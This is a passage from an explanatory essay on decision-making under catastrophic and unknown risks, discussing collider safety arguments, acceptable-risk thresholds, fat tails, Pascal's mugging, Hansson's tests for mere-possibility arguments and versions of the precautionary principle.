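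The Large Hadron Collider, or LHC, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva raised similar fears. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, estimated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC research programmes. Most of the public worry was about black holes, which the LHC might make if space has extra dimensions. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate at once by giving off Hawking radiation, but nobody has observed this radiation. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore asked what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. Their answer has three steps:

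1. Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge. Charged ones made by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived them.
2. A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, whereas a slower one from the LHC might stay. But black holes lose their charge by a process that relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. If black holes don't evaporate, they probably stay charged, and the first step applies.
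3. If they are neutral and stable anyway, their growth depends on the distance at which gravity starts to behave in the ordinary way. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to do any damage. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, which are small, very dense stars. Astronomers can see white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so every distance is covered.

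This argument is much stronger than one that depends entirely on Hawking radiation. Its second step is especially good because, if the theory is wrong and black holes are stable, they would probably also stay charged for the same reason, and the cosmic-ray evidence would then apply to them.

Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", and Ellis and colleagues concluded that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". Neither group published a probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, but argues that the chance that the estimate is wrong must be far larger.

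Ord and colleagues calculated how confident we would have to be in the LHC safety argument, using a world population of about 6.5 billion. If we would accept 1,000 expected deaths, which is generous, and put the chance of a serious flaw at only 1 in 10,000, the probability of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument. A physicist could reply that there is one, because a mistake about white dwarfs would leave the other steps standing, and disaster would still require extra dimensions and a failure of Hawking's theory. That seems a good reason to accept 0.15 per cent. But if we would accept only one expected death, this probability has to be below about 1.5 in a million, and it is much harder to be that confident about untested physics.

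Both colliders have since run for years without harm. This is weak evidence about who was right, since we would expect the same result whether the probability of disaster was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

### How much risk is acceptable

The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, left the physics aside and asked how small the probability had to be. His test is to suppose that the true probability equals the published limit and ask whether we would still go ahead. If not, the limit alone is not reassuring enough. He multiplied the limits for strangelets at RHIC by a world population of 6 billion:

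| Evidence | Upper limit on the probability over ten years | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the Moon, most favourable assumptions | 2×10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Number of exploding stars, main limit | 2×10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Survival of the Moon, most cautious assumptions | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |

Kent thought that no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He argued that a 2×10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, because society should be averse to risk and because N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. Alvaro De Rújula, a physicist who helped derive the second limit, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But he and his colleagues had said that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. At a risk of 2×10⁻⁸ per run, the expected number of catastrophes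 over that time is 1, so their limit is compatible with a high probability that the Earth would be destroyed.

These figures are limits, not estimates, and Kent stressed that the true probability may well be zero. He criticised how people used them. In the first version of their review, Jaffe, Busza and their co-authors described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed that description, declined to say what limit would be acceptable and rested their case on theory. Kent understood that the US government had by then authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to that version.

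Kent derived a stricter standard from British rules for radioactive waste, which aimed to keep the yearly chance of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. By the same standard, the yearly chance of an accident that would kill 6 billion people should be below about 10⁻¹⁵, and lower still if we count the people who would never be born.

One objection is that Kent counted the expected harm from the experiments but left out the benefits. He partly accepts this, but replies that benefits can at most justify a risk, whereas the physicists had claimed that the risk was negligible. Others propose an "asteroid test", by which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent finds this irrational, and I think most people would agree in other cases. For example, the owners of a factory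 that killed 10,000 people a year could not justify the deaths by pointing out that far more people die of old age.

Combining Kent's standard with the formula for flawed arguments reveals a more serious difficulty. If a safety argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, it can meet a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ only if the probability of disaster given a flaw is below 10⁻¹². Hardly anyone could justify such a low figure for a danger that physicists had taken seriously enough to study. The standard would therefore stop some experiments that are almost certainly harmless. Kent accepts that it might, but says it is too early to worry about this before anyone has identified real examples.

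Kent's proposals about procedure do not depend on the exact number. Physicists and administrators with an interest in RHIC had decided for themselves how much risk was acceptable. Kent wanted society to agree on a limit before anyone planned a particular experiment, and wanted people with no stake in the experiment to help assess the risk. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he also recommended appointing one team to argue that an experiment is safe and another to look for flaws. This would also help with model error, since people who hope for a particular answer are less likely to find the mistakes in it.

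### Losses without a limit

Kent could calculate an expected loss because he counted only the people then alive, which put an upper limit on the number of deaths. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2008) examined the case where nobody can put an upper limit on the damage. He found that under certain conditions the expected loss is infinite, a result known as the "dismal theorem".

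The first is the fat tail. The tail of a probability distribution covers the extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, such as a bell curve's, probabilities shrink very fast as outcomes get worse. In a fat tail they shrink much more slowly. Suppose future warming follows a bell curve, but scientists have to estimate the curve's width from limited records. They must then average their forecast over all the widths that fit the records, including a few large ones. Far from the centre, nearly all the probability comes from the widest curves, so the average has a fat tail even though each curve has a thin one. Weitzman showed that this happens even when people learn from new data as well as they can. The reason is similar to the one for flawed safety arguments. When something extreme happens, it is more likely that the model was wrong than that it was right and a very rare event occurred.

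The second idea is that each further loss hurts more than the one before. If people have already lost most of what they consume, losing a little more may mean starvation. Economists often express this with a formula such as

utility = −1/c

where c is consumption as a fraction of today's. Today's utility is −1. Cutting consumption to a tenth lowers it to −10, a loss of 9, and cutting it to a hundredth lowers it to −100, a loss of 99.

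Multiplying the losses by made-up probabilities shows how the two ideas work together:

| Consumption falls to | Loss of utility | Fat tail: probability | Expected loss | Thin tail: probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 9 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 1 in 100 | 0.09 |
| 1/100 | 99 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.099 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00099 |
| 1/1,000 | 999 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0999 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.0000001 |

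With the thin tail, the later rows add almost nothing and the total is about 0.091. With the fat tail, every row adds nearly 0.1, so the total grows without limit if the table continues forever. A society that maximised expected utility would then make almost any sacrifice for a slightly lower chance of disaster, and could not use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to decide where to stop.

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that Weitzman had made an important point about how analysts choose probability distributions, but replied that the theorem's conditions are limited and do not hold in many uncertain situations. The conditions can easily fail. In the table, the total would be only about 0.19 if each probability in the fat tail were a twentieth of the one before, rather than a tenth. The total would also be finite if there were a limit to how bad an outcome could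 be, which is plausible because a person can't do worse than starve.

Nordhaus's reply refutes the claim that the expected loss must be infinite, but much of the practical problem remains. If consumption can't fall below a thousandth of today's level, the fat-tailed total is 0.29. If the floor is a millionth, the total is 0.59. An analyst who considered only the first row would get 0.09. The result depends heavily on outcomes that nobody has observed, so studying the likelier ones more carefully won't settle it. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to its technicalities.

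### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Expected value can also lead to strange choices when every number is finite. Suppose a stranger asks you for £10 and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people. You think the probability that he is telling the truth is one in a billion. Refusing then has an expected loss of 1,000 lives, so you should pay if you maximize expected value. If you thought the probability was lower, he could name a larger number. Philosophers call this case Pascal's mugging, and they call a theory fanatical if it allows any probability of a large enough outcome, however tiny the probability, to override any certain good.

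Two replies weaken the case for paying the stranger, but neither is guaranteed to defeat it. The first is that his story becomes less believable as the number of deaths in it rises, but its probability may not fall as fast as the number grows. The second is that paying him might cause the deaths, but the chance of that may not exactly offset the chance that paying prevents them.

People sometimes dismiss warnings about new technology as Pascal's muggings. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that this objection isn't relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are far from tiny. The paper is right about the size of the claimed probabilities, but those claims still need evidence. The objection is more relevant to colliders, where the probabilities are tiny.

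It would be convenient if we could reject fanaticism and keep everything else, but Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that this has a price. Suppose that you are certain to get one extra year of happy life. Someone offers to swap it for a 99 per cent chance of ten years, and you accept. He then offers a hundred years, with a probability 1 per cent lower again, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and the probability by 0.99, so each looks like an improvement. After 2,000 swaps, your chance of getting anything is about one in 500 million. There are three ways to respond:

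- You can accept every swap, including the last. Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless.
- You can refuse at some point, and so turn down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny extra risk. They call this timid.
- You can say that each swap is an improvement but that the final ticket is worse than the first. You then deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

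Francis's *Summary*, a short account of their paper, gives everyday examples of the first two responses. It would be timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. It would be reckless to borrow £20,000 from a violent loan shark for a party because you might win the lottery tomorrow. The third response would leave you with the same problem as the parliament divided over nuclear waste, because you would be ready to replace whichever option you had chosen.

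One way to be timid is to treat all probabilities below some threshold as zero. The *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen notes that this protects us from Pascal's mugging. But it brings back the problem of the thousand experiments. The result also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If a reactor disaster has a probability of 1 in 100,000, we could divide it into a hundred versions according to which part fails first, and ignore them all. A defender could insist on grouping similar outcomes, but would have to say how similar they must be.

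Another way is to put a limit on utility, so that very large outcomes differ little in value. This stops the mugger, because beyond some point naming a larger number no longer helps him. It also prevents infinite expected losses. But it can have the unpleasant result that we should prefer a 63 per cent chance of killing everyone to the certain death of a billion people. Suppose that the badness of an event approaches 1 as deaths increase, and that a billion deaths score 0.632 while 8 billion score almost 1. The 63 per cent chance then scores 0.630, slightly less than the certain billion deaths. Kent's principle that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one implies the opposite preference. A higher limit would avoid this result, but the same problem would recur with larger numbers.

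Hayden Wilkinson thinks these problems are serious enough that we should accept fanaticism. He also says that people who reject it must sometimes make choices they know they would reverse after learning more, whatever they learned. That sounds irrational, but a fanatic can end up in the same position. Imagine a lottery ticket that pays £2 with probability 1/2, £4 with probability 1/4, £8 with probability 1/8, and so on for ever. Each possible prize adds £1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, although every actual prize is finite. Suppose you and a friend each hold one of these tickets. If you maximise expected value, then whatever you learn your ticket pays, you will pay a fee to swap it for your friend's unchecked ticket, which still has infinite expected value. You know this before you look, even though the two tickets are equally good at that point. Wilkinson's argument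 therefore doesn't clearly favour fanaticism.

Christian Tarsney proposes that we must choose one option over another only if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. We are very uncertain how good or bad the world will be whatever we do, and Tarsney shows that once we account for this, the rule often requires the option with the higher expected value. When that option's advantage depends on extremely small probabilities, we may follow expected value but need not. This gives a less arbitrary reason to treat the mugger differently from an ordinary danger, though the dividing line depends on how uncertain we are about the rest of the world, which is hard to measure.

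## Outcomes nobody has thought of or can confirm

People deciding about a new technology may worry about outcomes that nobody has described, or that nobody can confirm are possible. Hansson calls these unknown possibilities. The disasters people feared from colliders, by contrast, had descriptions that physicists could check. Unknown possibilities are a deeper problem than unknown probabilities because the list of outcomes is incomplete and may include some that are impossible.

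In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, Betz says that scientists verify a possibility by showing that it is consistent with current knowledge, and falsify it by showing that current knowledge excludes it. Scientists have done neither for many of the outcomes that people fear from new technologies.

### Specific fears and general ones

Hansson gives a series of fears about genetic engineering, which starts with the vaguest and ends with the most specific:

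1. It could have unforeseen catastrophic consequences.
2. It could create new life-forms, with unforeseen catastrophic consequences.
3. It could create new viruses, with unforeseen catastrophic consequences.
4. It could create new viruses that cause many deaths.
5. It could create deadly viruses that spread like influenza.
6. It could create modified AIDS viruses that spread like influenza.

If a modified AIDS virus began to spread like influenza, all six fears would have come true. But proving that this cannot happen would remove only the last fear, because genetic engineers might still produce another deadly virus or do harm unrelated to viruses. Biologists can investigate the specific fears because they know what to look for, but no experiment could refute the first fear.

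Suppose a regulator puts the probability of any catastrophe from genetic engineering at 1 in 1,000, including a 1 in 100,000 chance of one from an AIDS virus that spreads like influenza. If a virologist proves that such a virus is impossible, the total falls from 100 to 99 in 100,000. Even if scientists ruled out ten separate, equally likely disasters, 90 in 100,000 would remain.

A thorough search that finds no danger is still some evidence of safety. If the search would have found a real danger nine times out of ten, finding nothing lowers the regulator's estimate of 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000. If it would have found the danger only one time in ten, the estimate falls to about 9 in 10,000. The regulator should ask how often similar searches have missed something important. For a really new technology there may be no similar searches, so she has little reason to lower her estimate much.

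### Igniting the atmosphere

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might accidentally destroy the world. According to Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023), he thought the heat might make hydrogen in the air and water fuse into helium, which would release more heat and spread the reaction through the atmosphere. Teller and Emil Konopinski studied the problem for the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme. Their calculations convinced the project's scientists that the danger was negligible, and the project tested the first bomb in July 1945.

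The written report is by Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller and dates from 1946, according to IF PAN, a Polish physics institute. Hackaday dates it to about six months before the test, but the surviving report was written after the decision it supports.

The physicists reasoned that a reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. Nitrogen was the main fuel of concern. But hot electrons radiate energy, and most of it escapes without heating the air nearby, which is transparent to this radiation. Where data were missing, the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for instance by assuming that nitrogen nuclei react very readily. Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions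 is likely to be started".

Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical physicists, remembered a stronger result. In a 1991 interview, which undefined314 quotes on a physics forum, he said Konopinski had shown the disaster to be "incredibly impossible". The report is more cautious. It notes that the safety margin shrinks at extreme temperatures, though only bombs far larger than any then planned could produce them. The three physicists also left open a remote chance that the air might burn in some less simple way, and wanted more research because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. They added that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination.

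The calculations fairly convincingly ruled out one disaster, the burning of the atmosphere. Hansson points out that the group might equally have worried about some other catastrophic effect of the bomb that nobody had thought of, and that no calculation could have put this worry to rest. In the 1980s, for example, scientists warned of an effect that the calculations had not covered, that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could cool the climate and ruin harvests across the world.

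### The warning about polywater

In the 1960s, some chemists thought they had found a new form of water, called polywater, whose molecules joined into long chains or networks. In 1969 the journal *Nature* printed a letter warning scientists not to make any more of it. The writer feared that polywater might "grow at the expense of normal water under any conditions found in the environment", which could replace all the water on Earth and kill all life.

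Researchers soon showed that polywater did not exist and that impurities explained the samples' strange properties. Hansson observes that if scientists had obeyed the warning, nobody would have tried to repeat the experiments, and we might still not know this. Always giving in to fears of the unknown can therefore prevent the research that would show those fears to be groundless.

This doesn't prove that the experimenters were right to continue, because they discovered that polywater was harmless by doing what would have been fatal if the letter had been correct. A better defence is that they made their samples by condensing water in very thin quartz tubes, and water has been condensing in narrow cracks in quartz for billions of years without converting the oceans. Like the cosmic-ray argument for colliders, this gave them evidence about the danger before they did anything new.

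### Arguments from mere possibility

The writer of the letter had no evidence that polywater would spread, only the thought that it might. Hansson calls this a mere possibility argument, and distinguishes a negative form from a positive one:

- Negative: A could lead to B. B should not happen. Therefore we should not do A.
- Positive: A could lead to B. B should happen. Therefore we should do A.

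In the debate on nanotechnology, opponents argued against developing it because it could lead to new means of mind control. Enthusiasts supported development because it could lead to tiny devices that clear fatty deposits from arteries. Hansson noticed that each side saw how speculative the other's predictions were but played down the uncertainty of its own.

An appeal to a mere possibility can be a good argument. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun, "It could be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, even if nobody has grounds for thinking that it is. He loses nothing by putting it down. The same kind of argument is much less persuasive against research on nanodevices that would carry drugs to a diseased organ. The devices might prove toxic after many years of use, but they might also cure diseases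 better than existing treatments do.

The main trouble with these arguments is that anyone can construct one against anything. Raising the pensions of government officials could, through some long chain of events, lead to a nuclear war, and so could leaving the pensions unchanged. Nobody can act on every such possibility, so people have to choose among them, and they easily choose badly. They may consider only the possibilities that someone happens to have mentioned, or only those that support what they already believe.

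Evidence sometimes shows that a danger is more than a mere possibility. In Hansson's example, a smoker who hears that cigarettes could kill him replies that newspapers say the same about eggs and milk. His friend answers that scientists have shown that smoking kills about half of all smokers early. Such figures usually aren't available for technologies that do not exist yet, so Hansson proposes two tests that people can apply without them.

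### Testing for alternative effects and causes

The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite effect that the same technology could have. If that effect is at least as plausible and important, the original argument fails. Brain implants might let someone control other people's behaviour, but they might also restore disabled people's movement and sense of touch. Insect-sized flying robots might carry out military attacks, but they might also gather intelligence, which could prevent a war if countries are less likely to fight when they know more about each other. A critic could reply that terrorists might use the robots too, and a supporter could answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson does not decide who is right, but he values the test because it makes both sides examine their assumptions.

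(Strictly, if the two effects are equally important, they only cancel out. The opponent has lost an argument against the technology, but the supporter has not gained one for it.)

The test will rarely defeat a fear of catastrophe unless the technology might also prevent a catastrophe of similar size, because the benefit must be "at least as important" as avoiding the feared outcome. Restoring movement to paralysed people would be wonderful, but preventing a dictator from controlling a whole population seems more important. A government might also be able to allow the technology's medical use and ban its use for control.

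The test of alternative causes is whether the outcome depends on the technology at all. Critics of nanotechnology warned of a "nano divide" between people who have access to it and people who do not. But any useful new technology may have this effect, including whatever governments would fund instead, and there are already large divides in sanitation, food and medicine. The test also applies to hoped-for benefits. Nanotechnology might provide a cheap way to take the salt out of seawater, but so might biotechnology. Until someone can outline how nanotechnology would do this, cheap desalination is a reason to fund research in general, not nanotechnology in particular.

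Betz considers arguments of this kind weak and preliminary, because a closer look at all the effects of each option makes them unnecessary. Hansson would probably not object much, since he describes his tests as only a beginning. Scientific knowledge can help with the rest of the evaluation. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* uses examples to show that combining science with argument analysis can defeat claims that at first seem hard to refute. It also warns that debates on unrealistic scenarios can take attention away from treating and caring for patients.

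### When to take the unknown seriously

Some fears of the unknown pass both tests. Suppose that scientists have answered every specific worry about the new earthworm. They have shown that it does not increase erosion and does not catch more diseases than the common one. Hansson thinks it would still be reasonable to refuse to release it because it might do harm that nobody has thought of. It would not be reasonable to refuse a pension increase on the same ground. He suggests four things to consider:

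- Asymmetry: one option should involve more unknowns than another. We know no more about how a pension increase might cause a war than about how refusing it might, whereas releasing the worm is clearly more uncertain than keeping it. Without an asymmetry the unknown gives no reason to choose either way, but an asymmetry alone is not enough to make it important.
- Novelty: surprises come mainly from new and untested things.
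- Limits in space and time: if the effects can't spread far or last long, a surprise can do only so much damage. Pesticides that stay in the environment for decades have no such limits.
- Complex systems in balance: people may be unable to restore an ecosystem or the atmosphere after a major disturbance. Hansson says the same of economies, and takes this as a reason to reform them piecemeal.

When the unknown is serious by these standards, he recommends avoiding the option that involves more of it. This often means leaving a poorly understood system alone. His recommendation differs from political conservatism because it applies only to a special group of decisions and may conflict with what conservatives want.

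These criteria help people see where a surprise would do the most damage, but someone still has to find out whether the feared outcome is possible. Anyone who applied the criteria alone to polywater would have stopped the experiments, because the substance was new, people feared it could spread through every ocean and destroy every ecosystem, and not making it involved no similar danger.

### Five steps and a look back

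In 2011 Hansson combined these ideas into a procedure with five steps:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
2. Ask scientists to examine them, which may refute some and make others more specific.
3. Apply the tests of alternative effects and alternative causes.
4. Judge how serious the remaining arguments are by novelty, lack of limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems.
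5. Use hypothetical retrospection to find a decision that people could defend afterwards.

Asymmetry is missing from the fourth step because the tests in the third already deal with it.

Hypothetical retrospection means imagining that one of the possible futures has come about and judging today's decision from that point. The decision-maker uses her present values and only the information she had when she decided. It therefore differs from trying to avoid regret. Someone who refuses to put his savings into a risky company may regret it when the shares soar, but he can still say that he decided correctly given what he knew.

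For each option, the decision maker looks for the future in which choosing it would be hardest to defend. If some option is acceptable in every future, she chooses it. If none is, she chooses the option whose worst case is least unacceptable. This resembles maximin, except that she compares how defensible her decisions are instead of how bad their outcomes are. For example, a factory owner decides against a very expensive sprinkler system, and then there is a fire. He may still be able to defend his decision if a fire was very unlikely and the sprinklers would have used up the money for everything else.

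One objection is that imagining the future and looking back from it is pointless, because the decision maker ends up with the same information and values. Hansson answers that hindsight makes people think more concretely and seriously. Many accidents result from carelessness that nobody would defend afterwards. His answer is plausible, but when he proposed the method he had no data from people who had used it.

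Even if nobody can foresee a particular outcome, people can imagine that something unexpected has gone wrong and ask what they would then want to be able to say they had done. They would probably want to say that they had searched for dangers, started on a small scale, watched the results and kept the ability to stop.

### Releasing a substance into the stratosphere

Hansson also thinks that unknown dangers alone could justify refusing to release a chemical into the stratosphere, even for a good purpose. Suppose governments want to cool the Earth by releasing sulphur dioxide there, which forms droplets that reflect sunlight.

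They begin by listing possible harms and benefits. The release could damage the ozone layer, weaken the monsoon, start a conflict between countries or do something nobody has thought of. It could also prevent deadly heatwaves, save harvests or stop an ice sheet from collapsing.

Scientists then examine the list, using some evidence from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo, which put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. The Earth cooled by about half a degree for a year or two, and the ozone layer became thinner. This makes the fear of ozone damage specific enough to study. Scientists can drop the fear that one modest release would cool the Earth permanently, because the resulting droplets fall out within a few years. But Hansson's *Evaluating the Uncertainties* (2016) cautions that volcanic emissions differ from such a release in their chemistry and in how they spread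 through the atmosphere. A cooling programme might also continue for decades, much longer than an eruption.

In the third step, some of the arguments cancel out. The release might disrupt the monsoon, but so might the warming it would prevent, and until climate models can distinguish the two dangers, neither is a reason to choose one option over the other. The risk of conflict is also a weak argument, because countries may fight over the effects of a hotter climate too. The possibility of an unknown chemical reaction in the stratosphere remains an argument against the release, because nothing similar would happen without it. It is less clear how to count the general possibility of an unforeseen climate disaster, because greenhouse gases are also a new interference with a complex system and would disturb the climate even without the release.

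The seriousness of the remaining fears depends largely on the size of the release. A few kilograms would add almost nothing to what volcanoes already emit. A long programme would be new, affect the whole planet and disturb the climate in ways that might be hard to undo. Stopping it suddenly while greenhouse gas levels were still high could also be dangerous, because the warming it had held back would return within years.

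Finally, the governments look back from the future in which each option would be hardest to defend:

| Option | Future in which it is hardest to defend | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Start a full programme now | An effect nobody predicted ruins harvests on several continents | Warming was already doing harm, but a smaller trial might have revealed the effect |
| Release a very small amount and measure the results | Politicians rely on the technique and stop cutting emissions | The release itself did no damage, and the organisers had warned against relying on it |
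| Do no research and release nothing | An ice sheet begins to collapse and nobody knows whether the technique is safe | The technique was dangerous, but studying it need not have been |

The small trial seems the easiest to defend. Someone who thinks any trial would inevitably lead to a full programme will disagree, and may prefer to continue the research with computer models and volcanic data alone. The five steps leave that dispute open, but narrow it from a vague argument about tampering with nature to the question of whether governments could stop after a trial.

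### Putting the unknown into a formula

Decision theorists have tried to include unknown possibilities in their models, and each model requires an assumption about what nobody knows. The most direct approach is to add a catch-all state, such as the column headed "anything else" in the earthworm agency's table. According to *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, by Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, the economist Mark Machina described it as a last state labelled something like "none of the above", with a very ill-defined consequence. To calculate with it, people have to assume how likely a surprise is and how good or bad it would be. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole proposed doing this for contracts, with the parties assigning a probability to unforeseen events as a group and further probabilities to the gains or losses those events might bring them.

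Such probabilities are much easier to assign in retrospect. Dominitz and Manski describe a study by Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent of why the US central bank was slow to fight inflation in the 1970s. Cogley and Sargent assumed that at the end of 1959 the bank gave a probability of 1 per cent to each of two theories of the economy that nobody had yet developed. Officials in 1959 could not have assigned a probability to either theory, because they did not know what it was.

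Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø asked how people should change their beliefs when they become aware of a new possibility. In their model, the old possibilities all lose the same fraction of their probability, so the ratios between them stay the same. Suppose the agency gives a probability of 0.99 to the worm being harmless and 0.01 to it ruining the soil. Then someone realises that it might spread a disease that kills trees, and the agency gives this a probability of 0.1. The other two probabilities fall to 0.891 and 0.009, and the first is still 99 times the second.

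The rule gives no method for choosing the 0.1. Keeping the ratio may also be a mistake. If the agency's biologists overlooked the disease through carelessness, they may have been careless about the soil too, and the agency should raise the probability of ruin relative to that of harmlessness. In later work, Karni and Vierø considered people who expect to discover something they cannot yet imagine. Such people have to assign a utility to a consequence that they can't describe and that may not exist.

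Simon Grant and John Quiggin (2013), as quoted by Dominitz and Manski, compare an option whose consequences people understand well with one that is "subject to unfavorable surprises". If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis that includes only the known risks will make the unfamiliar option look better than it is, which gives a reason for precaution. This argument doesn't require them to describe the surprises, only to assume that most are unpleasant. That assumption is plausible for a release into an ecosystem, since there are many more ways to damage a working system than to improve it. It is less plausible for laboratory research, where surprises have included X-rays and penicillin.

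In their own proposal, dated November 2026, Dominitz and Manski give each state a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which expresses how far it belongs on the list of possible states. These numbers are not probabilities and need not add up to 1, so the agency can raise one without lowering the others. The agency multiplies the results in each state by that state's degree of membership. A residual state covers everything that nobody has described, and for it the agency assumes only limits on how much better one option could be than another.

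In the earthworm table, releasing the worm is better than keeping it by 10 if it is harmless and worse by 1,000 if it ruins the soil. Suppose that harmlessness has a membership of 1 and ruin has 0.002. The weighted advantage of release is then

1×10 − 0.002×1,000 = 8.

Suppose the residual state has a membership of 0.01, and in this state keeping the worm would be better than releasing it by anything from 0 to 5,000. This subtracts between 0 and 50 from the 8, so the sum no longer shows which option is better.

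A weighted version of minimax regret does give an answer. Releasing the worm has a regret of 2 if it ruins the soil and up to 50 in the residual state, so its largest regret is 50. The largest regret for keeping the worm is 10, which arises if it is harmless. The agency should therefore keep it. It would release the worm if the limit of 5,000 were below 1,000. (Weighting doesn't work for maximin. If every result is positive, a state with a membership of 0 gives every option a score of 0, which is then the worst score for all of them. A state that the agency considers impossible would thus make all the options equal.)

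Dominitz and Manski admit that people may find it hard to give the residual state a degree of membership, and plan to study whether real decision makers find the idea useful. The limit on the loss may be easier to justify, because Hansson's criteria can guide the choice. If the agency releases a sterile strain on one remote island, the worm can hardly destroy more than the island's soil and wildlife, whatever it does there. But if the worm can breed and reach every continent, the agency has no good reason to set the limit at 5,000 rather than 5 million.

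## The precautionary principle as a decision rule

An agency that cannot tell whether a surprise would cost 5,000 or 5 million cannot calculate an expected loss, but it still has to decide. Many laws and treaties invoke the precautionary principle in such cases. Lawyers and philosophers have worded the principle in many ways, and only some versions would allow the agency to release the new earthworm.

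### Threat, evidence and response

Most versions of the precautionary principle have three variables: how bad a threat must be, how much evidence of it is needed, and how people should respond when both conditions are met. The table sets out three official texts, all of which Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) cite in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, an article on AI and international law.

| | Threat | Evidence | Response |
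|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration (1992) | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Anything short of full scientific certainty, with no lower limit | Governments may not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| European Commission's communication (2000) | Effects on health or the environment that conflict with the EU's chosen level of protection | A scientific evaluation that gives reasonable grounds for concern | Proportionate measures, which officials review as evidence comes in |
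| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Harm from activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature | Nobody fully understands the possible harm | The activity should not proceed |

The Rio version is weak because it only stops governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason for inaction. They may still do nothing for some other reason, such as the cost. The World Charter's version is strong. A regulator who took its wording literally would stop almost every new technology that might seriously harm nature, because hardly anyone fully understands the effects of a new technology in advance.

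The Commission's version lies between the two. Officials must examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, but according to the communication, their judgement of what is proportionate "cannot be reduced to an economic cost-benefit analysis". They may, for example, protect people's health even when the economic costs exceed the economic benefits.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle often also shift the burden of proof. Under a 1992 convention on the north-east Atlantic, states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea had to report studies showing that the dumping would not be hazardous. How heavy this burden is depends on the standard of proof. For example, a company can show that its worm does not spread a particular fungus, but not that the worm will never do harm that nobody has thought of.

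It makes sense to set the three variables together. If biologists can describe how the worm might ruin the soil but have never seen it happen, their account may be enough to justify a fence and regular soil tests. The agency could reasonably ask for more evidence before banning the worm permanently, and for less if the worm threatened a continent's farmland instead of one valley's.

### Gardiner's core version

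In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a version that would be hard to reject. He started from maximin and the conditions under which John Rawls had thought it reasonable. In Gardiner's version, people should follow maximin when four conditions hold:

1. They have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
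3. The other options could lead to outcomes that they cannot accept.
4. Those outcomes are realistic and not merely imaginable.

Suppose a country already grows plenty of food, the worm would make that food slightly cheaper, and soil biologists have found a plausible way for the worm to ruin the soil but cannot say how likely it is. All four conditions hold, so the agency should keep the worm in the laboratory. If people were going hungry, the larger harvests would matter a great deal and the second condition would fail. Gardiner's version would then no longer require the agency to follow maximin.

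The conditions also explain why maximin is wrong for Harsanyi's air traveller. He has reliable probabilities and cares very much about the better job, so two of the conditions fail.

A little algebra shows why the conditions work together. Let G be the gain from the risky option if all goes well and L the loss if it goes badly, both measured from the guaranteed minimum. The risky option has the higher expected utility only if the probability of the loss is below

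G/(G + L).

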